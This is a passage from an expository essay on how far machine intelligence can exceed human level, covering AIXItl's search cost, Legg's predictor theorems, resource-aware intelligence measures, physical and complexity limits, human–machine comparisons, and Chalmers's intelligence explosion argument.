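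Even so, the theorem implies that people could get the benefits of a superhuman program without having to discover it. If a program of length l, using t steps per round, outperforms people, and there is a short enough proof of its performance, AIXItl will do at least as well as the program is proved to do. The instructions for AIXItl are also very short, because they consist of a fixed procedure and the three limits.

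### The cost of trying everything

AIXItl needs about 2^l × t steps per round, because it runs about 2^l programs. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of steps. If l is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, a program would fit in a standard text message, but there are about 10^301 programs to run.

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd estimated that all the matter in the universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. He also gave a deliberately high estimate of the number of operations human-made computers had performed in the two years before he wrote, around 2001. The table compares these figures with an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022 that performs about 10^15 operations per second. It treats one operation as enough to run a program, which is far too generous.

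| Computer | Operations | Longest programs it could try |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 for a year | 3 × 10^22 | about 75 bits |
| All human-made computers for two years, around 2001 | 10^31 | about 103 bits |
| The universe since the Big Bang | 10^120 | about 399 bits |

A quantum computer could search a list in roughly the square root of the usual number of tries. Searching all 1,000-bit programs would still take 2^500 tries, or about 3 × 10^150.

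The search for proofs takes even longer. If proofs can have up to P bits, checking them all takes about P² × 2^P steps, and P has to be larger than l because a proof about a program must contain a description of the program. Hutter later avoided multiplying the running time by 2^l, but his method adds an even larger fixed delay.

These figures rule out blind search, but there are other ways to find a good program. A modern neural network contains billions of bits, and nobody found it by trying all networks of that size. Training starts with a bad network and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce its errors. Genewein and colleagues observe that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from more efficient search. However, training is not guaranteed to find the best program within the limits.

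### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

Someone who wanted to start an intelligence explosion might look for a short "seed" program that could learn everything else. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of bits of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Here, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The theorem limits a short seed program even if it has unlimited time, memory and data.

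The proof uses the evader from Hibbard's guessing game, which runs a copy of the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts. The evader is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every predictor fails on some sequence barely more complex than itself. A predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to a million bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about a million bits. Legg also showed that a predictor with a complexity of little more than n bits can learn all sequences of complexity up to n bits.

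The theorem still applies to a seed that rewrites itself. The seed's original program determines how it responds to each new bit, including how it modifies itself, so the seed and all its later versions count as one predictor. There is a computable world about as complex as the seed that it will never learn to predict, however often it improves itself. Legg points out that the same limit applies to agents that seek rewards, because they need to predict the results of their actions.

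But this is much less alarming because Legg also proved that one simple predictor can learn any sequence that some program generates fast enough, meaning that from some point on the program has produced the nth bit after fewer than 2^n steps. The predictor works like the one in Hibbard's game, except that after seeing n bits it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. Any program that generates a sequence this predictor can't learn must repeatedly take at least 2^n steps to reach the nth bit. Beyond the 400th bit, that is more operations than Lloyd's limit for the whole universe, so no physical process is likely to generate such a sequence for long.

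The simple predictor is just as physically unrealistic. It runs about 2^n programs for about 2^n steps each, so it also exceeds Lloyd's total after about 200 bits. A predictor that has to answer quickly can fail on a sequence that is only slightly slower to compute than its own predictions. Legg notes that his theorem carries over to measures of complexity that count running time. In practice, a short program can make up for its lack of knowledge only by searching for an impossibly long time. The obvious alternative is to give it knowledge at the start, which makes it longer.

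Hutter also worried that human intelligence may depend on the enormous amount of computation evolution has done. Our genes may store results that a short program could not reproduce in a reasonable time. He suggested copying the information from genes or brains into a machine. Training models on human writing now does something similar, although it captures only what people have put into words.

Legg's last theorem shows that for n above some bound, which he expects to be around 1,000 bits, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it describes. That program would itself be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the theorem that such a predictor must be complex. Legg concluded that at some point the development of very general predictors has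 to become mainly experimental.

### Charging for resources

The Legg–Hutter score ignores how much computation an agent needs, because its environments wait for each action. Hutter's example is breaking RSA, a widely used encryption system. RSA protects messages with a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. The instruction "find the primes, then decode" is short, so AIXI would need very little data to learn it, but carrying it out could take longer than any real computer has. An agent that finds the primes in a second earns the same score as one that takes a trillion years. Hutter considers this separation of data efficiency from computing efficiency a key insight of his theory.

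Researchers have proposed several measures that do count resources, but they don't all charge for the same thing.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, from 2002, weights hypotheses much as Solomonoff's prior does but also takes into account how long each program runs (*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, 2020). In a variant from *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), a program of n bits that runs for t steps has weight 2^(−n)/t, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit. A 100-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps has weight 2^(−140), and a 130-bit program that runs for 2^5 steps has weight 2^(−135). The second is therefore 32 times more probable, although on Solomonoff's prior it would be about a billion times less probable. The same paper proves that this variant's predictions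 are worse than Solomonoff's by no more than a logarithmic factor when the data come from a process whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the data's length.

Replacing the universal prior with the speed prior makes AIXI computable, though Genewein and colleagues say it remains impractical. The speed prior penalises worlds that take long to compute, but it does not penalise slow agents, so the two code-breakers would still tie if it supplied the weights in the Legg–Hutter score.

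Ben Goertzel's *efficient pragmatic general intelligence* does charge the agent. He proposed it in 2010 and restated it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). It averages an agent's performance over chosen sets of goals and environments, then adjusts for the computational effort spent on each goal. For simplicity, Goertzel combines time, memory and energy into one quantity. If the adjustment is a simple division, the results can be odd:

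| Agent | Reward | Resources used | Reward per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful planner | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.0009 |
| Quick planner | 0.3 | 100 | 0.003 |
| Program that always presses the same button | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

If a measure of intelligence divides performance by the resources used, a program that always presses the same button would easily score highest, because it uses almost no resources. The score also rises when the hardware improves, even if the agent's decisions stay the same. An agent that moves to a chip using half the resources would double its score, so every speed explosion would count as an intelligence explosion.

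Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this problem by holding the machine fixed. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, they call a program *bounded optimal* if no other program running on the same machine would do better on the same tasks. A long computation counts against a program only if the delay worsens its performance. They proposed that AI could usefully be defined as the study of such programs, but admitted that this claim might not hold up over time.

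A bounded-optimal program exists for any finite machine and fixed set of tasks. A machine with 1,024 bytes of memory can hold at most 2^8192 different programs, and at least one of them must have the highest expected score. Leike and Hutter showed that in the unbounded case, by contrast, every program has a better one. On fixed hardware, therefore, software improvements must eventually stop, which gives some support to Hutter's doubt that intelligence could explode in a society with fixed computing power. But this argument doesn't establish how much the software would improve first, and finding the best program may take far more computation than running it.

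Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets it if, given a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program on hard enough problems. The standard is useful only if the factor is small. A factor of 2 requires a computer twice as fast, but AIXItl's factor of 2^1000 is out of reach.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise from these to the tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. A chess program that plays a million games to reach the level a person reaches after a thousand could therefore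 be a poor learner even if it plays well.

This definition handles memorised skill well but covers computation less fully. A system that learns from ten examples by searching for a century has used very little experience. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, counts using less computing power as part of efficiency. One speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet's measure also has a limit, because no learner can extract more information from its examples than they contain.

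### What physics allows

Bounded optimality moves the question from programs to machines, since a better machine raises the ceiling. Physics limits how much better machines can get:

| Limit | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer: least energy to erase one bit | kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature |
| Bremermann: most bits processed per second | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 for one kilogram |
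| Bekenstein: most bits stored in a region | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10^42 for one kilogram in a one-litre sphere |
| Speed of light: fastest signal | c | 3 × 10^8 metres per second, or 30 centimetres per nanosecond |

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, m the mass, R the radius of the region and E its energy, including the energy of its mass. The constants are Boltzmann's constant k, Planck's constant h, and ħ = h/2π.

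Landauer's limit holds because information cannot vanish. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, when a computer erases a bit, the information goes into something nobody tracks, such as the motion of molecules, and this produces heat. Operations that can run backwards, such as turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, lose no information and need not produce heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do every calculation using only reversible operations. Landauer's limit therefore applies to computers that erase bits, as today's do, but a fully reversible one could in principle avoid it.

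Critics say Bremermann's limit rests on a misinterpretation of the uncertainty principle. Lloyd uses a later result by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which allows a system with energy E at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. For one kilogram this is 5.4 × 10^50, four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting the work among more components doesn't raise the total, since each component gets less energy and runs more slowly.

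Only black holes reach the Bekenstein bound, so a computer made of ordinary matter would store far less.

The larger a single mind is, the longer its parts take to communicate, because no signal can travel faster than light. A signal takes at least 43 milliseconds to cross the diameter of the Earth, so it could make the round trip between opposite sides of an Earth-sized computer at most about 12 times a second. In a device 15 centimetres across, it could do so about a billion times a second. Great size is therefore more useful for running many minds in parallel than for running one fast train of thought.

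### How far away the limits are

Today's computers run far below Lloyd's speed limit. Even if each of an H100's 10^15 operations per second counts as a thousand elementary ones, a kilogram of matter could in principle do more than 10^32 times as many. Lloyd says conventional computers fall short because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, and because they use billions of electrons to store a bit that one particle could hold. But reaching the limit would require complete control over all the energy in a kilogram of matter, about as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases, and Lloyd says there is no guarantee that such limits will ever be reached.

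Landauer's limit is a more realistic comparison for ordinary chips. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^(−13) joules, enough to erase 240 million bits at the limit. The operations work on 16-bit numbers and may erase many bits each. If each erases a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. Genewein and colleagues estimate the long-run improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times per year. If energy efficiency improved at the same rate, closing that gap would take about 30 years, and engineering problems would probably stop the improvement earlier.

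Genewein and colleagues also cite Perrier (2025), who uses Landauer's principle to derive lower bounds on the energy that intelligent algorithms need. Such a bound shows that some performance is impossible with a given amount of energy, but not that anyone could build a machine that comes close to the bound.

No comparable figure exists for software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 3 per year. Another ten years at that rate would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 59,000, but nobody knows whether programs still have that much inefficiency to remove. For most useful tasks, nobody has proved a minimum amount of computation close to what today's programs use.

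### Problems that stay hard

Computational complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Any artificial agent is a program, so theorems about what programs can do apply to it, however intelligent it is. If a problem takes 2^n steps for n items, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 10 more items in the same time. For such problems, exponential growth in computing power would lead to only linear growth in the problem size an agent could handle.

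Mathematicians have proved that some problems have no fast method of solution. One is perfect play in chess on boards of any size, for which the number of steps must grow exponentially with the size of the board. For many other problems, this is only a conjecture. A salesman looking for the shortest route through 60 cities and back to the start has about 7 × 10^79 routes to choose from. Better methods avoid checking them all, but every known method that always finds the shortest route can take time that grows exponentially with the number of cities. Deciding whether there is a route below a given length is an *NP-complete* problem. Solutions to these problems are easy to check, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. Most experts believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

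The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the stronger conjecture that a particular NP-complete problem needs exponential time. Genewein and colleagues mention "candidate refutations" that AI systems produced in 2026. Even a correct refutation need not make these problems easy. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis but still need 2^1000 steps when n is a million.

Genewein and colleagues give the usual reply to the complexity objection, which is that the results behind it are mostly about worst cases. They say a method will be slow on some inputs, but those may never come up in practice. In 2006, researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. *Exceeding Computational Complexity Trial-and-Error Dynamic Action and Intelligence* (2023) argues that a particular instance may have a method that needs far fewer resources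 than the general one, and that finding it takes intelligence.

An agent can also settle for a good answer rather than the best one. Fast methods can guarantee a route on a map at most 50% longer than the shortest, and they usually get within a few per cent. A chess player needs only to play better than the opponent, who also has trouble finding perfect moves.

The reply works less well where only an exact answer will do. Someone trying to break a code gains nothing from a number close to the secret prime. For some other problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other, even a rough approximation is hard in the worst case.

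Good approximations also reduce the advantage that greater intelligence could bring. If a delivery company's routes are already within 1% of the shortest possible, even a perfect planner could shorten them by no more than 1%. An agent far more intelligent than people would have a large advantage only on problems where people's answers are still far from the best and better ones can be found with a feasible amount of computation.

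## How much room there is above human level

How much a more intelligent agent could gain depends on how close people already are to the best possible performance. Hutter thought people might score so low on the Legg–Hutter scale that a rise towards its maximum would look like an explosion to them, even though the scale is bounded. He also considered that people might already be near the top, in which case machines with enormous computing power but similar senses would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them. He doubted this but could not rule it out. In *Hutter on Singularity*, Robin Hanson interpreted him as unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a person, rather than just faster, but sure that there was lots of room for improvement overall.

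Hutter's two possibilities differ in whether people could understand a fast society of machines by watching a recording of it in slow motion. People could if human intelligence is near the maximum, but might not if it is far below it.

### Which humans?

The amount of room above human level also depends on which humans we compare machines with. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system at the level of a median individual. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models already are.

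Their standard for artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is far higher. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and culture of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform this group on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The group is limited to 2010 technology so that it can't win by building an ASI first. A system that only matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would fall between AGI and ASI.

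A large group does not always outperform its best member. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote with advice from strong young players. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by comparing an ASI with the best a large group could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size.

There could be a lot of room above a median person but very little above a well-run research field. An argument that machines will easily surpass a median person is therefore weak evidence that they will surpass a research field.

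### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that there is no room above human level in what can be understood, because people are "universal explainers" who can come to understand anything that anyone can explain. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reply to the suggestion that some of reality is beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If people lack only speed and memory, Deutsch says, they can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He adds that brains, like computers, are already universal, so no machine could carry out a kind of computation that a person could not. He dismisses the idea that people might lack something else as one more claim that the world cannot be explained.

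On the Dwarkesh Podcast he applied this to differences between minds. He said that if a difference in their brains kept some people from feeling love, an artificial device could supply the missing signals. He argued that the only relevant differences are in hardware and software, and concluded that people and AGIs "have the same range". The host, Dwarkesh Patel, questioned whether anyone could extend a brain's speed and memory so freely.

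alanf, a LessWrong commenter who defends Deutsch, adds that if people learn to write AGIs, they will be able to simulate them. Speed and memory would then not limit human understanding, so critics need to say what other limit there is.

One reply is that someone can run a computation without understanding it. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* cites John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The man doesn't understand Chinese, even if the rules as a whole do. Einstein's pencil made him cleverer because the important results went back into his head, where he could reason with them. The commenter could build a gigantic computer that simulated a human being in perfect detail and still not understand the simulation.

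Whoever is right about understanding, Deutsch's argument puts no limit on performance, because universal computers can differ enormously in speed. At one operation per second, a person with pencil and paper would need about 30 million years to do what an H100 chip does in one second. Performance also depends on the program. The same laptop can run a beginner's chess program or one that beats the world champion, but somebody has to find the better program first.

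Even if machines could differ from people only in speed and memory, they could outperform every human organisation. Deutsch's claim, if true, sets a maximum for what people can eventually understand, but it does not determine how soon they understand it or how well they act in the meantime.

### Chance, chaos and the brain's energy

In some domains, chance limits how well anyone can do. No strategy can win in the long run at a fair roulette wheel, or at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses at random. Genewein and colleagues list imprecise measurement and incomplete knowledge among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, for example, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

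But the fact that a limit applies to everyone doesn't mean that people have reached it. In forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run in the 2010s, the best volunteers predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than ordinary volunteers predicted them 100 days ahead, so chance wasn't what held the ordinary volunteers back. Genewein and colleagues also admit that it's hard to tell from their list of limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, stop ageing or restore the climate.

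Hutter takes the near-optimal view seriously because behaviour once called irrational often makes sense when one knows the person's real goal. But this shows at most that people choose sensibly among the options they know about. A fourteenth-century doctor may have done everything reasonable for a patient with plague, and an antibiotic would still have worked far better. The doctor lacked knowledge, and acquiring knowledge faster is one of the main things a more intelligent agent might do.

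One physical argument that there is little room above human level is that evolution has pushed the brain close to the limits of energy efficiency. The brain uses about 20 watts. Hutter cites estimates that it performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second, which would make it 35 to 350 times more efficient than an H100. Each operation would still use 700,000 to 7 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit at body temperature. Those who think the brain is near the limit reply that this minimum is the wrong comparison, because each operation involves many bits and sending reliable signals along nerve fibres takes much more energy than erasing a bit.

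Even if they are right, the argument applies only to operations per joule. It doesn't show that the brain makes the best use of its operations, and machines don't have to run on 20 watts. On these estimates, H100s supplied with 100 megawatts in a data centre would perform as many operations as 14,000 to 140,000 brains, despite their lower efficiency. If the brain's energy efficiency is nearly optimal, that would make superhuman machines expensive but wouldn't rule them out.

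### Why evolution need not have stopped near the top

Hutter says there are no good arguments that people are near the top of possible biological intelligence, and that the case for placing them near the top of what machines could reach is even weaker. People differ from dogs, and dogs from worms, in more than speed, which suggests that further gains of the same kind are possible.

This extrapolation is weak by itself. In noughts and crosses, one could also rank a random player, a child and a careful adult by skill, but no player could rank above the adult, who already plays perfectly.

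A better argument for room above human level is that evolution favours offspring, and favours intelligence only where it leads to more of them. Hutter cites research finding that more intelligent people now tend to have fewer children. Larger brains also need more food and make birth more dangerous, neither of which matters to a machine. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that people are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. Civilisation took thousands of years to develop, while brains evolve over hundreds of thousands, so a species would start building a civilisation soon after it became intelligent enough. But how far human intelligence is from the maximum remains unknown.

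Human performance has also risen a great deal without any comparable change in the brain. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the recent growth in human abilities to culture and the division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he'd had to hunt and farm to survive, whatever books he owned. Writing, mathematics and colleagues let a person solve problems that an equally gifted person without them could not. So past human performance was not a biological maximum, and presumably today's isn't either. Because human level changes over time, this is another reason to fix the date in the definition of ASI.

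### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow as computers improve:

- *Input and output.* A language model can take in several books in seconds.
- *Processing speed.* More computing power lets a system think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- *Memory.* Both working memory and the capacity to memorise can be far larger than a person's.
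- *Moving between machines.* A system can transfer to better hardware, perhaps while it is running.
- *Exact copying.* A copy includes everything the original has learned, and can be stopped, stored and restarted.
- *Sharing experience.* Copies can train on each other's records, and identical ones can even exchange the adjustments that learning makes to their networks.

Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the skill is lost when the surgeon retires. If a machine learned surgery equally well, a hospital could run as many copies as it had hardware for.

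Most of these advantages are differences in speed, memory and number, so Deutsch could accept them all. The case for exceeding human level is strongest for large groups of machines. Genewein and colleagues think AI is "unlikely" to level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives count. They are less sure what a group of identical systems gains beyond working in parallel, because human groups also gain from members who know different things.

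They also mention two possible disadvantages. The brain does a good deal of analogue computation, which could use less energy than digital computation. Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep models of the world because they can take in and express far less information than their brains process. A machine that can read and transmit everything may never need such models, and so may not develop them.

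Research on expertise suggests where a single machine might improve on a single expert. Kaj Sotala reviewed this research in 2017, focusing on pattern recognition and mental simulation. An experienced firefighter, for example, recognises the type of fire, thinks of something that has worked before and imagines how it would go this time. Sotala concluded that prediction has limits but that AI could still improve substantially on people in both abilities. Experts can learn only as many patterns as a lifetime of practice allows. Someone who studied ten chess games a day for 50 years would see about 180,000, while DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours of training. However, AlphaZero needed far more games than a person does to become good, and nobody can supply experience at that rate outside games and simulations.

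### Chess as a measured case

Skill at chess has a ceiling, but computers have shown that human world champions are well below it. Magnus Carlsen's highest Elo rating was 2882, while the strongest engines are rated around 3600 on computer lists. Ratings on the two kinds of list are not strictly comparable, but a difference this large would give the engine about 98% of the points in a match.

Chess engines that run on a laptop beat all three human baselines (amateurs, champions and any group of champions who consult each other). They also come close to meeting a stricter definition of ASI that Genewein and colleagues considered, under which adding a large group of people to the system makes almost no difference. In tournaments around 2005, people who used chess programs could beat the programs alone, but today's engines gain little from human help.

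How far the engines are from perfect play is uncertain. Top engines nearly always draw against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers use lopsided openings to get decisive games. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, a perfect player might not win many games against the engines either. If it won one game in ten and drew the rest, its rating would be only about 35 points higher than theirs. By this measure, there may be far less room above the engines than between the engines and people.

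But two engines can also draw because they have the same blind spots. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program stronger than any human, using a strategy that another program had found by searching for weaknesses. A perfect Go player could presumably beat the program with many such strategies.

Chess endings provide a firmer comparison, because computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces. Some of these positions take more than 500 moves to win with best play, and grandmasters can't explain the purpose of most of the moves. Hutter's slow-motion test gives a clear result here, since people can study each move for as long as they like and still not follow the plan.

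Chess has exact rules, no hidden information and unlimited free practice, so it shows that a bounded task can have a lot of room above the best human players, but not that most tasks do. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, have none.

### Tests derived from the Legg–Hutter score

A few researchers have tried to estimate Legg–Hutter scores. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated environments by writing programs at random in a language with a few simple commands. Longer programs are exponentially less likely, so random sampling already gives simple environments more weight. The estimate is therefore just the agent's average reward across the sampled environments.

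In each round, the program reads the agent's past actions, then outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. They ran each of the others twice, the second time with every reward negated, so an agent that acts at random scores zero. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

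| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits earlier actions for a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same, but also adjusts how fast it learns |
| MC-AIXI | Learns to predict its environment and plans by simulating possible futures |

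Legg and Veness expected this order. MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI, lost its lead in shorter episodes because it learns more slowly. More planning time raised its score consistently, but larger models of its environment seemed to stop helping beyond a certain size.

The test distinguishes weak agents from somewhat better ones, but it can't show how much room is left. In some environments the reward doesn't depend on what the agent does, and after both runs these add zero to every agent's score. The highest possible score is therefore below 100, but nobody knows how far below. No people took the test. Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments and couldn't understand many of those with programs of about 30 symbols.

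Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tested people in *Comparing humans and AI agents*. They built worlds of three to nine connected cells, in which two characters called Good and Evil moved in fixed, repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The player could see everything but did not know which character was which. A player could score well by working out Good's pattern and following it.

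Twenty people from a university department, aged 20 to 50, each played seven of these worlds for a total of 350 moves. Q-learning, the table-keeping method in the middle of Legg and Veness's ranking, played the same worlds. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random play would average zero. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex, and the correlation between complexity and reward was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

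Taken literally, this would mean that doctoral students and lecturers, who probably do better than the median person at such puzzles, are no more intelligent than Q-learning, a simple algorithm from 1989. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was at fault. Q-learning cannot hold a conversation or learn a trade, and they did not consider it very intelligent. Although they had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations on similar worlds, they mainly blamed the choice of environments. Weighting simple environments heavily fills the test with short patterns and leaves little chance to build on earlier knowledge or deal with other agents, both of which people are good at. Legg and Veness likewise suspected that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

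In *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, two members of the team, later wrote that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". They pointed out that it lacked noise and social behaviour and did not adapt to the player. The full version they had proposed would keep making the environments faster and more complex, and would score an agent by how far it got rather than by its average. Such a test would be better for measuring room above human level because it would not run out of harder tasks.

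The criticisms are reasonable, but the researchers rejected the result because it disagreed with what everyone already believed about people and Q-learning. If they change the environments until people come out well ahead, the new scores will partly reflect that belief, which is a problem if the universal measure is meant to place people on an absolute scale. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether some learning algorithms might do about as well as people on their measure, so the prototype's result may be close to what the true scores would show. In that case, the Legg–Hutter score would be a poor measure of the abilities that matter in this dispute.

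### Where systems stood in late 2026

Without a reliable general scale, we can still compare people and machines task by task. By late 2026, AI systems had surpassed the best humans in several areas besides games. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any expert could. Genewein and colleagues list more recent results, including a proof from OpenAI that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a proposed proof of a conjecture about the advantage of quantum computers. OpenAI also released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once, many with proofs that a computer can check line by line, but warned that the others could contain errors.

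If a system proves something that a whole field has failed to prove, it has outperformed the field on that problem. But people hear mainly about the problems that systems solve, and few open problems in mathematics have had 10,000 experts working on them for ten years. Such proofs are strong evidence of room above individual mathematicians, and weaker evidence that systems can meet the standard for ASI even within mathematics.

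In software, the difference is partly speed. Genewein and colleagues report that AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. An engineer who translated 500 lines a day would need 1,000 working days. A hundred such engineers could in principle do it in ten, though coordinating them would take longer. So the system was roughly a hundred times faster than an individual at this task, and perhaps no faster than an ideal organisation.

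Genewein and colleagues also describe clear weaknesses in learning continually, working with very large amounts of information at once and planning reliably. A median employee remembers last month's mistakes and gets better at the job over years. A system that can prove new theorems may still be worse at this kind of learning, so the same system can be above human level in some abilities and below it in others, even when the baseline is an individual.

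ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, tests for this kind of gap. The puzzles come without instructions, and people can solve every one. A system that fails some of them is worse than people at working out an unfamiliar situation, whatever else it can do. Even a perfect score shows only that a system has caught up with people on these puzzles. The benchmark can't measure how much room there is above human level, because it includes nothing that people cannot solve.

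Most tests have a similar limit, because people write the questions and have to be able to check the answers. Genewein and colleagues consider the design of a practical test of general intelligence beyond human level an unsolved problem. Open scientific problems don't have this limit, but systems solve them too rarely for researchers to measure steady progress.

### The abstraction barrier

Machines might also do well on human tests because they have absorbed human ideas, but get stuck when they need ideas that no human has had. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that no AI system was anywhere close to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies, and that this partly explained why systems failed in new situations. Systems have changed so much since then that her assessment is no guide to what they can do now. Alexander Lerchner,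 who co-wrote the Google DeepMind report, has proposed a more permanent obstacle, which the report calls the *abstraction barrier*.

Lerchner argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that something which experiences the world must first connect those symbols to reality. On this view, a system trained on human writing can recombine concepts such as force and cause but cannot discover new ones. The report gives the example of a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. It seems very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, gravitation or electromagnetism.

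The example compares one model with the whole of science, so it is less damaging than it looks. No individual in 1600 could have reached general relativity either. But Newton invented calculus and a theory of gravitation from roughly the knowledge described, plus some new observations. A fairer test, which would compare the model with the best individual expert, is whether it could get as far as Newton did.

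Lerchner's underlying argument is also directed mainly at a different claim, that language models or future AGIs could be conscious, according to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026). He objects to inferring from a machine's behavior that it has experiences. One could accept this and still think that a machine without experiences could find useful new concepts. If a program connected to a telescope learned to group its data in a way that predicted the motion of planets better than any human theory, its predictions would be just as accurate whether or not it felt anything. Lerchner's argument implies a limit on machines' abilities only if discovering concepts requires experience, and that premise is doubtful.

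AlphaZero is some evidence against the barrier. It became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi without learning from human games, so it could not have copied its understanding of good positions from people. A defender of the barrier can reply that people had already supplied the board, pieces and rules. The harder test is to start from raw data, such as camera images or laboratory measurements, and find concepts that nobody has supplied.

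Genewein and colleagues reply that even if the barrier kept every individual system near human level, large groups of fast systems could still go far beyond it. This would work for tasks that need only existing concepts, such as checking every combination of known drugs. It works less well for ASI as they define it, which must outperform ten thousand experts working for ten years on virtually all tasks. Those experts can come up with new concepts, so a group of machines that never could would not meet the definition. The reply therefore holds only if new concepts can emerge from the group even when no member can form one alone. That may be possible, since human concepts also developed through many people's work, but human groups have members who can form concepts.

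The more direct remedy is to let systems learn from sensors and experiments as well as text. They would then have to test new concepts against the physical world, where chemical reactions, biological processes and weather take time to unfold. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this could limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of experimental science. That would slow progress above human level but not prevent it.

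## Whether a system can design a more intelligent successor

The usual proposal for how machines could become more intelligent than people is a chain in which each machine designs a better one. I. J. Good asserted in 1965 that this chain would follow once a machine surpassed people at design. Chalmers broke this reasoning into premises so that critics would have to say which one they rejected.

### Chalmers's argument

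In this argument, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" one far beyond that.

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Each step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build them. Lacking the ability does not count as a defeater, because if it did, the conclusion would be almost trivially true.

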